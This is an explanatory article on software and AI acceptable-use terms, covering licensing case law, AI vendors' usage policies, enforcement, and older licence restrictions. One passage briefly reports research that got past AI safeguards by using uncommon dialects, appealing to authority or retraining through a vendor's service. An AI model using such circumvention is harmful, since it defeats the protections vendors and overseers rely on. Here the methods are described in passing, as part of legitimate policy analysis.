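# Acceptable-use terms for software and AI: does open disclosure make a vendor's restrictions legitimate?

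## What are acceptable-use terms, and what makes them binding?

Acceptable-use terms are the parts of a software contract that limit what a customer may do with the product. Vendors have set such limits since software was sold on discs, and companies that sell access to artificial intelligence models now do the same. Some terms protect the vendor's income, for instance by prohibiting resale. Others prohibit conduct the vendor objects to, such as harassing other users or spreading disinformation. A single list of a vendor's prohibitions is usually called an acceptable-use policy or usage policy.

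One of the leading cases is *ProCD, Incorporated, v. Zeidenberg* (1996), decided by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In 1994 Matthew Zeidenberg bought SelectPhone, a telephone directory on five CD-ROMs, at a shop in Madison, Wisconsin. It sold for about $150. The vendor, ProCD, had spent more than $10 million compiling the listings from over 3,000 directories. It charged businesses more than it charged the public, and the licence in the consumer edition allowed only non-commercial use. Zeidenberg ignored the licence and set up a company that resold the listings over the internet for less than ProCD's commercial price. ProCD sued, and the court held that the licence bound Zeidenberg even though he had paid the full price for the discs.

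Acceptable-use terms legally bind a customer who has agreed to them, and American courts have spent three decades working out what counts as agreeing. It is a separate question whether agreement, even after open disclosure, also makes the restrictions legitimate. A vendor that discloses its limits before the contract binds the customer can answer a complaint by pointing out that it hid nothing and that the customer could have gone elsewhere. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and the US Department of War (the Department of Defense's name for itself since September 2025) went to court in 2026 over limits of this kind.

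### The documents

A vendor's restrictions can appear in several documents. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment*, Judge Consuelo Callahan (2010) describes two agreements that came with Blizzard's online game World of Warcraft. An end-user license agreement (EULA) covered the program installed on players' computers, and separate Terms of Use covered the online service it connected to. Players had to accept both more than once, and anyone who refused could return the program for a refund. Blizzard put its bans on cheating and on spoiling other people's games in the Terms of Use. Other vendors put such bans in a separate acceptable-use policy that the main contract refers to.

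All of these are standard-form contracts, which the vendor writes and the customer can only accept or reject as a whole. A large customer can sometimes negotiate the terms of an enterprise contract instead.

### How a customer comes to agree

Shrinkwrap licences take their name from the plastic film around boxed software. According to *Consumer and Online Licensing*, the industry wanted more protection than the law gave it because buyers could copy programs so easily. Vendors therefore put a paper licence under the film and treated opening the package as agreement. ProCD used a variant in which it stated on the box that restrictions applied, then printed them in the manual and displayed them on the screen every time the program ran.

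The trial court held that the licence came too late to bind Zeidenberg, because nobody can agree to hidden terms. On appeal, the Seventh Circuit disagreed. It reasoned that a seller may decide what conduct counts as acceptance, and ProCD had invited buyers to accept by using the software after a chance to read the licence, with a refund if they disliked the terms. Zeidenberg tried the program, saw the licence on a screen he could not get past without indicating acceptance, and kept the discs. The court observed that people routinely pay for insurance policies and airline tickets before they see the detailed terms. It rejected the concern that sellers could add whatever terms they liked, because a buyer who opens a box and finds a demand for another $10,000 can return it.

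The court also made an economic argument. ProCD could keep the consumer price low only if businesses could not buy the consumer edition for commercial use. If it had to charge everyone the same price, it might have priced out a household that valued the directory at $200. On this view, a limit on use is a feature of the product, like the number of listings, and a customer who dislikes it should look for a rival vendor. That argument is persuasive where rivals exist and refunds are easy to get, but much less so elsewhere. The court did not have to decide whether the limit was fair, because Zeidenberg never argued that it was unfair. The judges left the ordinary contract defences available, including unconscionability, which lets a court refuse to enforce a term that is imposed unfairly and unfair in content.

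For software delivered online, the nearest equivalent to tearing open a box is clickwrap, where the customer must click a button such as "I agree" before getting or using the product. With browsewrap, the vendor merely posts its terms somewhere on the site and treats continued use as agreement. The Second Circuit case *Specht v. Netscape Communications Corp* (2002) involved both a clickwrap licence and something close to browsewrap. Netscape gave away a browser and a plug-in, SmartDownload, for downloading files. Anyone installing the browser saw its licence in a scrolling window and had to click "Yes". The plug-in had no such step. Its page showed a "Download" button at the bottom of the screen, and only visitors who scrolled past the button would find an invitation to review the licence, whose text was two clicks further on.

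Users sued, alleging that the plug-in reported their downloads to Netscape, and Netscape tried to send the claims to private arbitration under the licence. The Second Circuit, applying California law, refused. It held that clicking a download button does not show agreement to contract terms if the user has not been told that it will. An online vendor must give reasonably conspicuous notice that terms exist, and the customer must unambiguously show assent. The judges saw no conflict with the ProCD ruling, because Zeidenberg had been shown the licence every time he ran the program. They also distinguished a case in which a company queried a domain-name database every day, knowing the owner's terms, and its continued use counted as assent without a click. Most customers never read the terms, but under this test the terms can still bind them.

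Courts still ask the Specht questions, and the answers can depend on fonts and button labels. In February 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, examined three successive sign-up screens from the fitness-class service ClassPass. Each was a sign-in wrap, in which a line of text near a button links to the terms. The majority held that none of them had bound the customer, as the law professor Eric Goldman recounts in his blog post *The Ninth Circuit Has a Lot to Say About Online Contract Formation* (2025). On one screen the text referred to "signing up" while the button read "Continue". Judge Bybee, dissenting, thought that a customer who had passed three notices and entered a credit card number had plainly agreed, and predicted that small design differences would now produce opposite results.

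That April, the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce another sign-in wrap, according to Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements*. *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that a district court then held a different ClassPass screen binding, partly because its heading was clearer. Courts consistently rule against browsewraps, according to FindLaw. A signed, negotiated contract avoids most of these problems, because a customer who has bargained over a document can hardly deny knowing that it exists.

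### Selling a copy and licensing its use

Zeidenberg had to follow the terms because he had agreed to them. Vendors can sometimes also restrict people who never agreed to anything, but they rely on copyright to do so.

Someone who buys a book owns that copy and may resell it without asking the copyright owner. Lawyers call this the first sale doctrine, and it goes back to a 1908 Supreme Court case, *Bobbs-Merrill v. Straus*. A publisher had printed a notice in a book warning that any retailer who sold it for less than a dollar would infringe the copyright. The restriction was openly disclosed, but it didn't bind the retailers, because the publisher's control over distribution ended with the first sale and the publisher had no contract with them.

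Software vendors avoid that result by not selling copies. They keep title to every copy and grant the customer a licence, which is permission to use it. Under *Vernor v. Autodesk, Inc.* (Callahan, 2010), another Ninth Circuit opinion, a customer is a licensee when the copyright owner specifies that it is granting a licence, significantly restricts transfer of the software, and imposes notable restrictions on use.

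The case concerned AutoCAD, a design program. An architecture firm had accepted Autodesk's licence on the packages, on screen and in the text of a settlement agreement, so a negotiated agreement can include standard terms. The firm later upgraded for $495 a copy, instead of paying $3,750 for a new licence, on the understanding that it would destroy the old discs. It sold them instead to Timothy Vernor, who listed them on eBay. Vernor had never accepted the licence or installed the program, but the resales still infringed Autodesk's copyright because the firm had never owned its copies and so had no ownership to pass on. Vernor's customers also infringed when they installed the software, because installing a program copies it, and only an owner or a licensee may make that copy. Callahan notes that if the firm had owned its copies, reselling them would have broken its promise to Autodesk but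 would not have infringed copyright.

Autodesk defended the rule by arguing that licensing allows cheaper editions for students and discourages piracy. Vernor's side, which included eBay and the American Library Association, answered that the rule could wipe out the market in used software, force buyers to trace the history of every copy, and spread to books and films. Callahan took both sets of arguments seriously but left the choice between them to Congress. The test is awkward because every part of it depends on what the vendor chooses to write, though the same court held in *UMG v. Augusto* that a "licensed, not for resale" label on promotional CDs did not create a licence. *Recent Cases Should Make Software Licensors Review Their Distribution Methods* (National Law Review, 2011) draws on that decision, among other rulings, in advising vendors to check how they distribute their products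 as well as how they word their terms.

Ownership matters less when the software runs on the vendor's machines, as the law blog Internet Cases pointed out in its post on *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010) on the day of the ruling. A customer of a hosted AI model receives answers but no copy of the model, and so has nothing to resell.

### Conditions and covenants

A licensee who breaks the rules does not always infringe copyright. Some terms are conditions, which limit the permission itself, so a person who breaks one may be copying without permission. The rest are covenants, which are promises. A lawsuit over World of Warcraft tested this distinction. Michael Donnelly's company, MDY, sold a program called Glider that played the early levels of the game unattended. It sold about 120,000 licences and took in $3.5 million. Blizzard's terms prohibited such bots, so players who used Glider broke their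 contracts. Blizzard also argued that these players infringed its copyright, since running the game copies it into the computer's memory, and that MDY was liable for helping them. The trial court agreed and entered judgment for $6.5 million, which also covered other claims.

The Ninth Circuit rejected the copyright theory. Blizzard's terms did not make the licence depend on obeying the bot ban, and courts prefer to read an ambiguous term as a covenant rather than a condition, because people who fail to meet a condition can lose everything they bargained for. Clearer drafting would not have helped Blizzard either, because a breach infringes copyright only if it has some connection with the rights that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying, distributing or adapting the work. Callahan borrows an earlier case's example of a licence to make one copy of a book on the understanding that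 the licensee will not read the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would infringe copyright, but reading the last ten pages would only break the contract, because copyright does not cover reading. Without this rule, a software vendor could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement, because every use of a program involves copying it.

The rule has an exception for failure to pay, and its limits are unclear. *Ninth Circuit’s Mixed Opinion in Glider/WoW Bot Case* (2010), on Eric Goldman's blog, raises the question of how to reconcile the rule with *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, in which another appeals court found infringement where a user had ignored an open-source licence's terms on crediting authors and disclosing changes. The two may be consistent, since those terms governed the copying and modifying of code, but this is not obvious.

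A vendor can recover much more money for copyright infringement than for a broken covenant. For a broken covenant, it can generally recover only the loss the breach caused, and it may end the service if the contract allows. For infringement, it can claim its losses plus the infringer's profits, or statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work, and it can ask for injunctions, seizure of copies and legal fees. Copyright also binds people who never agreed to the licence. The Seventh Circuit remarked that someone who found SelectPhone lying in the street would not be bound by ProCD's licence, though copyright would still restrict copying of the program.

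Where there is no copyright, a vendor has to rely on contract alone to enforce its terms. The Seventh Circuit assumed that nobody could copyright ProCD's listings and enforced the licence anyway, reasoning that a contract affects only its parties. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that contract alone will help AI companies much. They argue that copyright largely does not cover a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or its output, and that some courts will not enforce a contract that bans copying material copyright leaves free to copy.

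A March 2026 ruling was more favorable to contract claims. Reddit had sued Anthropic for scraping its forums in breach of its user agreement, and Anthropic argued that this was really a copyright claim. Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to a California state court. Rijo (2026) stresses in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that the order decided which court should hear the case and took Reddit's allegations as given.

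### Promises and barriers

In September 2005, Blizzard launched Warden, software that helped enforce the ban on bots in its terms. Warden scanned a player's computer for bots before letting it connect and kept checking during play. The ban was a contractual restriction, which exists only as a promise and is enforced by ending service or suing, while Warden was a technical restriction, a limit built into the product. An AI company can likewise prohibit a use in its terms or train its model to refuse requests for it.

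People can get around technical barriers. Autodesk required an activation code to keep AutoCAD running, and the architecture firm wrote the codes on the box it sold to Vernor. Donnelly reworked Glider until Warden seldom caught it, sold extra protection from detection for five dollars a month, and explained in an email that he wanted to make continued detection too expensive for Blizzard. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits selling tools that get around certain access controls, and the Ninth Circuit held MDY liable under it for selling Glider, even though Glider's users had infringed no copyright. A federal statute therefore protected Blizzard's barrier, while only contract law supported the players' promise. A barrier can also stop a customer who has never heard of it, whereas a contractual restriction cannot bind anyone without some form of notice and assent.

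## What do AI companies forbid, and how do they enforce it?

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compares the usage policies of 30 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar products. Klyman counted 127 distinct prohibitions. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them, OpenAI's 46, Meta's 44, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates six. Disinformation and harassment were listed most often, by 26 developers each. Only 21 named child sexual abuse material or other harm to children, which Klyman takes as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to the gravity of the harm. But all 30 also banned illegal content in general, which includes child sexual abuse material, so the count is weaker evidence for that than it appears.

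Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their policies since. Anthropic's current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, and OpenAI's followed on 20 November. Most of the current bans are meant to prevent harm, keep the vendor within the law or protect its business, and some plainly serve more than one purpose.

### Preventing harm

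The companies agree about the worst uses but differ considerably about the rest. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars customers from using Claude models to design or produce weapons, including conventional ones, or to write targeting software. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) similarly ban developing, buying or using weapons. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter and has no entry for weapons. It prohibits inciting violence and facilitating illegal activities, but a lawful arms manufacturer would not obviously be doing either.

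AI companies' rules on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water treatment plants, differ widely. Anthropic bans disrupting it, but lets customers connect Claude to industrial equipment if a qualified person can watch the equipment and stop it. OpenAI prohibits automating high-stakes actions in critical infrastructure without human review. Meta is stricter with its Llama models, whose weights anyone can download subject to a licence. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electric company that manages the grid for the city of Burlington and wants Llama's help. The utility may not use Llama for that purpose, however careful it is and whatever certificates it holds.

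Rules on professional advice have loosened in one respect. Klyman found that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI restricted legal and financial advice. Anthropic now lets businesses use Claude to help give individuals such advice if a qualified person reviews it first and the individual is told that AI was involved. The same conditions apply to decisions about hiring, credit, housing and several other matters, although some decisions wholly in the individual's favor, such as paying an insurance claim, do not need review. OpenAI asks that a licensed professional be involved when the advice would normally require a license.

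The companies' rules on politics have diverged. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI were among nine developers that explicitly banned political uses such as campaigning and lobbying. OpenAI still does, and its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning as producing or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Anthropic's current list targets deception and voter suppression, so an honest campaign leaflet no longer appears to break it. OpenAI is more permissive on sexual content. Its list covers non-consensual content and anything involving minors but has no general ban for adults, whereas Anthropic prohibits erotic chats and Google prohibits pornography.

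Some new rules respond to new model capabilities. In September 2025, Anthropic added a section on attacks against computers and networks, explaining that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had created new risks of large-scale abuse (Anthropic, 2025). The current policy also makes customers responsible for the actions of agents they build and prohibits sustained, needless cruelty towards the models.

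### Keeping within the law

More than 40 of Klyman's 127 categories concerned content that may be illegal anyway, such as fraud or malware. A vendor that also bans this content in its contract can close an account without waiting for a prosecutor.

Other entries apply one jurisdiction's law to customers elsewhere. OpenAI bans inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of them. Both rules closely follow prohibitions in the European Union's AI Act, but OpenAI applies them worldwide. Meta adopted six of the Act's prohibitions in its global AI policy, according to Somantix Ledger, a newsletter about terms of service. They include bans on social scoring and on scraping facial images indiscriminately for recognition databases. A customer in Texas who objects to such a term is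 objecting both to an EU law and to the vendor's decision that one global policy is simpler than several.

Chinese law has a similar effect. In April 2024, the terms of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, banned content "subverting state power, overthrowing the socialist system, and undermining national unity", along with content that damages the honor of the state. Klyman traces this language to Chinese regulatory guidance and found nearly the same list at Baidu, another Chinese developer. These terms governed DeepSeek's own service. The company released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a short open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses, so people running R1 on their own computers had not agreed to these bans.

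### Protecting the vendor's business

Vendors also restrict competition. Developers can train a new model on an existing model's answers, a technique called distillation that is much cheaper than building the same abilities from scratch. In Klyman's survey, six developers banned training on their models' outputs and another 16 banned using their models to build a competing service. The remaining eight had no explicit ban.

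The current rules depend heavily on how the customer gets the model. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) prohibit using the service to develop competing models, and ConductAtlas found the ban still in place in May 2026. (An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the vendor's servers.) Meta's own paid service, the Meta Model API, launched with a comparable ban in July 2026. But Meta has loosened the rules on models that people download. It prohibited training on the outputs of Llama 2 and Llama 3, then allowed it from Llama 3.1 onwards. In August 2026 it released a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, under the Apache 2.0 licence (Meta, *Muse Glimmer Model Card*, 2026). Apache 2.0 has no use restrictions. In *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026), Amanda Brock, chief executive of the industry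 body OpenUK, contrasts this with Llama's more restrictive licence but points out that Meta has kept back the training data and code.

| Model or service | May a customer train other models on its outputs? |
|---|---|
| Claude | Only with Anthropic's authorisation |
| OpenAI's models | Not to make substitutes for them, unless the customer's contract allows it |
| Gemini API | Not to develop competing models |
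| Meta Model API | Not for competing models, unless Meta authorises it in writing |
| Llama 3.1 and later | Yes, but if the customer distributes the new model, its name must start with "Llama" |
| Muse Glimmer | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes |

OpenAI's ban is the most elaborate. It covers using OpenAI's models to write training tasks, to score or rank another model's answers, or to select that model's training data, even if someone else does the training. The ban applies only to models intended as alternatives to OpenAI's own. OpenAI justifies it on safety grounds: distillation can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. This is a real concern, since a competitor could copy a model's skill at finding software flaws and leave out the refusals. But the clause does not stop a customer from training a non-competing model with no safeguards. Substitutes for a frontier model may be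 the ones most likely to be dangerous, but commercial rivalry still fits the ban's scope better than safety does.

Some restrictions depend on the customer's size. Alibaba's licence for Qwen-VL, an image and text model, excluded firms with more than 100 million users, as Klyman notes. Meta's API terms excluded platforms with more than 700 million monthly users until Meta dropped that limit in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026).

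### Who gets different terms

Customers with no bargaining power start from the published policy, but governments can often get different terms. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal authority if it judges that the contract and safeguards adequately limit the harm. Claude Gov, its version for US national security agencies, came with its own terms. OpenAI prohibits national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses until it has reviewed and approved them. Even approved customers must preserve human judgment over the use of force and may not use its models for mass domestic surveillance. Meta invites government agencies and their partners to contact it if Llama's terms prohibit their intended use. Google keeps a general power to make exceptions where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

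Until January 2024, OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI deleted the ban, reportedly to make partnerships with armed forces easier, and now has a system of permission. Klyman had warned that under private contracts, the developer and its client know what the client may do, while regulators and the public see only the standard policy and may assume it is complete. OpenAI now publishes principles for its national security work, which helps, but outsiders still cannot learn the terms of an individual exception from general principles.

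Companies and researchers outside government can apply for fewer technical restrictions. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program for people whose legitimate work its safeguards would otherwise block. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes how Anthropic released one model in two versions in November 2026. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's usage policy covers all its products, so a security firm with access to Mythos still may not break into a stranger's network, even though Mythos has fewer technical restrictions than Fable.

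This arrangement makes sense for knowledge that is useful for both attack and defence, because the vendor can judge the applicant when it cannot judge the request. It also gives the vendor considerable discretion over who may do advanced work in a field. Google has used a milder version, in which API customers could lower some safety settings themselves but might need Google's approval for the resulting application.

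Terms can also vary with price. In August 2026 Meta began sorting its API models into standard and discounted tiers. According to ConductAtlas's copy of the terms, customers of the discounted tier agree that Meta may train its own models on their prompts and the answers. Meta does not train its models on standard customers' content.

Resellers face extra conditions. OpenAI requires any platform that gives others direct access to its models to get approval first, and since September 2026 Meta has required written permission to resell access through an intermediary. Both rules help the vendor know who is using its models, which is important for enforcement.

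### From refusal to lawsuit

Vendors start enforcing their restrictions during training. Klyman quotes OpenAI as saying it removed some prohibited material from GPT-4's training data and then trained the model to refuse certain requests. Meta trained Llama 2 to avoid risk categories that matched those in its usage policy. Vendors can also add classifiers, programs that examine requests or answers and block some of them.

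Such barriers are cruder than the policies behind them. Anthropic tells customers that hitting a block does not by itself mean they have violated anything. In June 2026, after criticism, Anthropic said it would tell users when it rejected a request or passed it to a weaker model over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users...*). Customers can read a policy in advance, but a silent downgrade looks like an ordinary poor answer, and customers who don't know about it can't complain about it or switch vendors because of it.

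Refusals trained into a model remain when a cloud company hosts it, but whether the classifiers are used depends on what the vendor and the host have arranged. A customer that holds the weights can leave out the classifiers and retrain the model until it stops refusing. Hosting the model does not make the safeguards secure either. Klyman cites experiments in which researchers got past safeguards by writing in uncommon dialects or appealing to authority, and others in which they removed refusals through a vendor's own retraining service. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore also prohibit circumvention in their policies, and OpenAI prohibits unsolicited safety testing.

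The next step is monitoring. A vendor that hosts its own model can inspect what customers type and what they receive. Google combines automated systems with human reviewers, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page. Anthropic says, in describing its voluntary commitments, that it uses classifiers and accepts reports from outsiders. Customers of Meta's API must agree to let Meta keep and process their content to detect violations. This is intrusive, and Klyman points out that it could lead to privacy breaches if the vendor protects the data badly. Chinese providers have less choice about intervening because regulations adopted in 2023 require them to act against illegal use, with measures ranging from warnings to ending the service.

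A vendor may not see prompts or answers when people use its model through a cloud partner. Under Meta's October 2026 terms for models on other companies' platforms, Meta receives neither, though it may get account and usage data, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. Someone else then has to enforce Meta's policy, and the platform may be poorly equipped to do so. When Klyman wrote, Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers whose policies differed widely. Klyman found little evidence that such platforms had built the tools to enforce each policy separately. Anthropic's policy also binds people who use Claude through a cloud provider, but Anthropic may not see the same things there as on its own service.

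Vendors cannot monitor how customers use a model once they have downloaded its weights. Meta acknowledges that it cannot access the inputs or outputs of a downloaded Llama model unless someone sends or publishes them. It therefore relies on others to report violations, and its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* gives an email address for doing so. Adding a rule that one cannot enforce takes little effort, and Klyman suggests that the difficulty of monitoring helps to explain why developers who released weights had more prohibitions on average than those who did not (24.5 against 20).

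A vendor that suspects a violation may warn the customer. Google sends a notice once it has confirmed one. Developers used to rarely explain their enforcement. An earlier blog post by Klyman, with the same title as the survey, reported that only two of ten leading developers gave users any justification when they enforced a policy, and only three disclosed how they enforced it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) now grades companies on whether they disclose how they enforce their policies and how often. A vendor may need a partner to deliver the warning when the customer uses the partner's platform, and it must first identify a customer who downloaded the weights.

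After warnings, the companies may suspend or terminate access, but they require different amounts of evidence. Google refers to repeated violations, after which it may restrict a person's whole Google account as well as the AI products, a severe penalty for someone who keeps their email there. Anthropic may slow, limit, suspend or terminate access on suspicion of a violation alone. OpenAI may withhold access if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. All three let customers appeal.

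Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It had reported 1.45 million bans for the previous six months (in January 2026) and 690,000 for the six months before that (in August 2025). The eightfold increase within half a year does not show that dangerous use rose by the same amount, because one person can open many accounts, and Anthropic tells users that it also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or signing up from an unsupported country. The 2026 reports list these grounds, whereas the earlier ones mentioned only the usage policy. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic reported 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals, so about one appeal in 24 succeeded. This could mean that the original decisions were nearly all correct or that the reviewers were hard to persuade.

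A vendor that hosts its own model can terminate a customer's access by closing the account. When customers use the model through a partner's platform, the partner usually controls the account, so the vendor needs the partner's cooperation or a contractual right to demand it. Termination has only legal effect once a customer has downloaded the weights. Meta can end a customer's permission to use Llama, but the files will keep working.

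A lawsuit is the last resort, and it matters most when the vendor cannot cut off access to the model. That is also where the vendor's legal position is weakest. A licence for weights is generally a copyright licence, which is worth little if Henderson and Lemley are right about copyright and weights. Klyman adds that a developer may be unable to sue people who received the model from one of its licensees, and that the licensee may have no duty to enforce the terms against them. Companies with legal departments will probably comply anyway to avoid the risk, but a determined abuser with a downloaded model has much less reason to. A hosting vendor could sue its customer for breach of contract, but it can usually stop the conduct faster by ending the service.

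### Two cut-offs

In 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to the Israeli military with very little information of its own. That August *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft began a review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain services, including cloud storage and AI services, for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. He explained that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The reviewers relied on Microsoft's own business records, which supported parts of the newspaper's account, and did not look at the customer's content. Smith acknowledged that the journalists had sources with information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy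 commitments.

Microsoft needed no court's permission to do this, even to a defence ministry, but its leverage was limited. It could refuse to take part in the surveillance but could not prevent it, because the customer could use another provider. Microsoft learned of the problem from the press, and *The Guardian* later reported that the unit had moved the data within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft also kept its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

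Anthropic prohibits business customers from using its services to build a competing product or train competing models. In August 2025, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Christopher Nulty, a spokesperson for Anthropic, said OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in direct violation of the terms. Hannah Wong of OpenAI replied that companies routinely evaluate each other's systems to measure progress and improve safety. She called the decision disappointing, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Nulty said Anthropic would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

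The two statements leave it unclear how much of OpenAI's use was evaluation and how much was ordinary programming work on a rival product. Anthropic did not have to prove the point to anyone before it acted. OpenAI could manage without Claude because it had its own coding models, but a start-up that had built its whole product on Claude would have been far worse off.

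## How far are AI restrictions like the limits in ordinary software licences?

A software company owns its product and generally has no duty to supply it. It can license fewer uses than the buyer would like, often at a lower price, and a buyer who dislikes the terms can look elsewhere. If ProCD may bar businesses from using its consumer directory, Anthropic should be able to bar the use of Claude in weapons design. On this argument, AI vendors are continuing a practice that every buyer of software, including governments, has lived with for decades.

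In 2026 the Department of War wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Several people compared these exclusions to ordinary limits on software use. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, complained in *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology, 2026) that commentators were treating an old question as a new one. "Contractors restrict the government's use of their products all the time," she wrote. Swenson observed in *Compliance Implications of Anthropic's Dispute with the Pentagon* that software firms typically sell under licences that allow such restrictions, and concluded that the government was "effectively claiming an exemption".

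Four trade associations made the same argument to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In their friend-of-the-court brief, TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), they described the affair as "a contract dispute about commercial contracting terms" that the department had inflated into a finding about national security. The associations have an interest in the outcome, because many of their members sell to the government on their own commercial terms and want to keep doing so.

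Some vendors' standard documents support the comparison between AI restrictions and ordinary licence limits. Apple's standard app licence gives US government users "only those rights as are granted to all other end users". An agreement from Oracle (2025), apparently written for federal buyers, prohibits using Oracle's hardware and built-in software to plan, build, maintain or operate a nuclear facility. The US government lawfully runs nuclear facilities, so an agency that signs this agreement gives up a lawful use.

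Most of the older limits had a different purpose from Anthropic's, though, and almost nobody has tested them in court.

### Older limits on use

In 2010, some people were amused that the terms of iTunes, Apple's music program, prohibited using it to make weapons of mass destruction. Schneier (2010), in *Terrorists Prohibited from Using iTunes*, concluded that members of al-Qaeda were in breach even when they paid for their songs. Apple's app licence of September 2025 still contains the clause. Users promise not to use an app "for any purposes prohibited by United States law", including the design or production of nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons.

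StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2010) says Apple included the clause to protect itself from export regulators, and the regulations make that plausible. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, a company needs a government licence to export a controlled item to most countries if it knows the buyer will use the item for nuclear explosives. Officials deciding on these licences consider the buyer's assurances. A promise in the terms costs Apple nothing and could help it show that it did not know of a forbidden use.

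Apple does not appear to have enforced its weapons clause against anyone. The clause is also a weak precedent for Anthropic, because it lists weapons as examples of what US law already prohibits. On the natural reading, then, a government laboratory that lawfully designs a missile does not break it. The Department of War could have accepted Apple's clause and kept every use it was asking for.

Sun Microsystems went further with its programming language, Java. In the licence that Hermann (1998) posted in *Java's capabilities*, Sun stated that it had not designed the software for controlling aircraft or running nuclear facilities, and the customer promised not to "use or redistribute the Software for such purposes". This did rule out lawful conduct, since anyone with the right permits may operate a nuclear power station. In a milder Sun licence, which Sipek quotes in *Licenses can be amusing*,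 the customer only acknowledged that Sun had not designed the software for nuclear facilities, and Sun disclaimed any warranty that it was fit for them.

Sun wanted to avoid paying for a nuclear meltdown, and had no evident moral objection to nuclear power. In a mailing-list discussion of clauses like Sun's, Johnson (2000), in *prohibiting use that would result in death or personal injury*, predicted that after a reactor accident lawyers would sue everyone, including whoever had paved the car park, and that a disclaimer would not keep a programmer out of court but at best might help at the trial.

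Sun and Oracle, which later bought it, added the nuclear sentence to some of their open-source licences too, in a strict and a mild version that differ by the word "licensed". SPDX's *BSD 3-Clause No Nuclear License 2014* describes the software as "not designed, licensed or intended" for nuclear facilities, while the variant in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BSD 3-Clause No Nuclear Warranty* only disclaims responsibility. In *xmlroff BSD with usage restriction*, Callaway (2008) refused to let the Fedora version of Linux include a program with the strict wording, because of the word "licensed". Saying that software was not designed for reactors gives customers useful information and lets them decide whether to take the risk, whereas refusing to license it for reactors takes that decision away from them. Callaway later added that Sun and Oracle agreed the clause made a licence non-free and had been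 willing to remove it.

There is little evidence that Sun enforced these terms. In a forum thread begun by ediazc, an anonymous programmer recalled working for a company whose plans for Solaris, Sun's operating system, drew objections from Sun's lawyers. The company's lawyers replied that a competitor was already using Solaris and brought up antitrust law. Even if the story is true, it doesn't show that the plans involved a reactor.

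In 2002, Douglas Crockford added a stranger restriction to the permissive MIT licence for his software for JSON, a format for exchanging data. SPDX's *JSON License* preserves the sentence he inserted: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." He has said it was his contribution to the War on Terror, when the president was pursuing evildoers. When a lawyer from IBM asked for an exception because the company could not vouch for its customers, Crockford gave IBM and its "minions" permission to use one of his programs for evil. Koch (2010), in *The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil*, reports that when a Debian developer questioned the clause, Crockford's final answer was "If you cannot tolerate the license, then do not use the software."

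The sentence caused trouble although nobody seems to have sued over it. Fedora's *Not-Allowed Licenses* includes the JSON licence. Pennisi, in *JSHint*, describes how the maintainers of a code checker derived from Crockford's JSLint tried to remove the clause. They thought it ridiculous and doubted that anyone could take them to court, but they felt bound to respect it. Crockford refused to release them from it. They then found a version of JSLint that he had allowed the Eclipse Foundation to distribute under ordinary MIT terms. By then more than 200 people had contributed to their own project, and they needed permission from everyone who had made substantial changes to the affected file. One contributor refused. They could not reach another, who had written much of the code, so they had to consider rewriting it. Dealing with the clause, a joke that no court had ever examined, took well-meaning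 developers months of work, and the clause is unlikely to have delayed anyone who intended harm.

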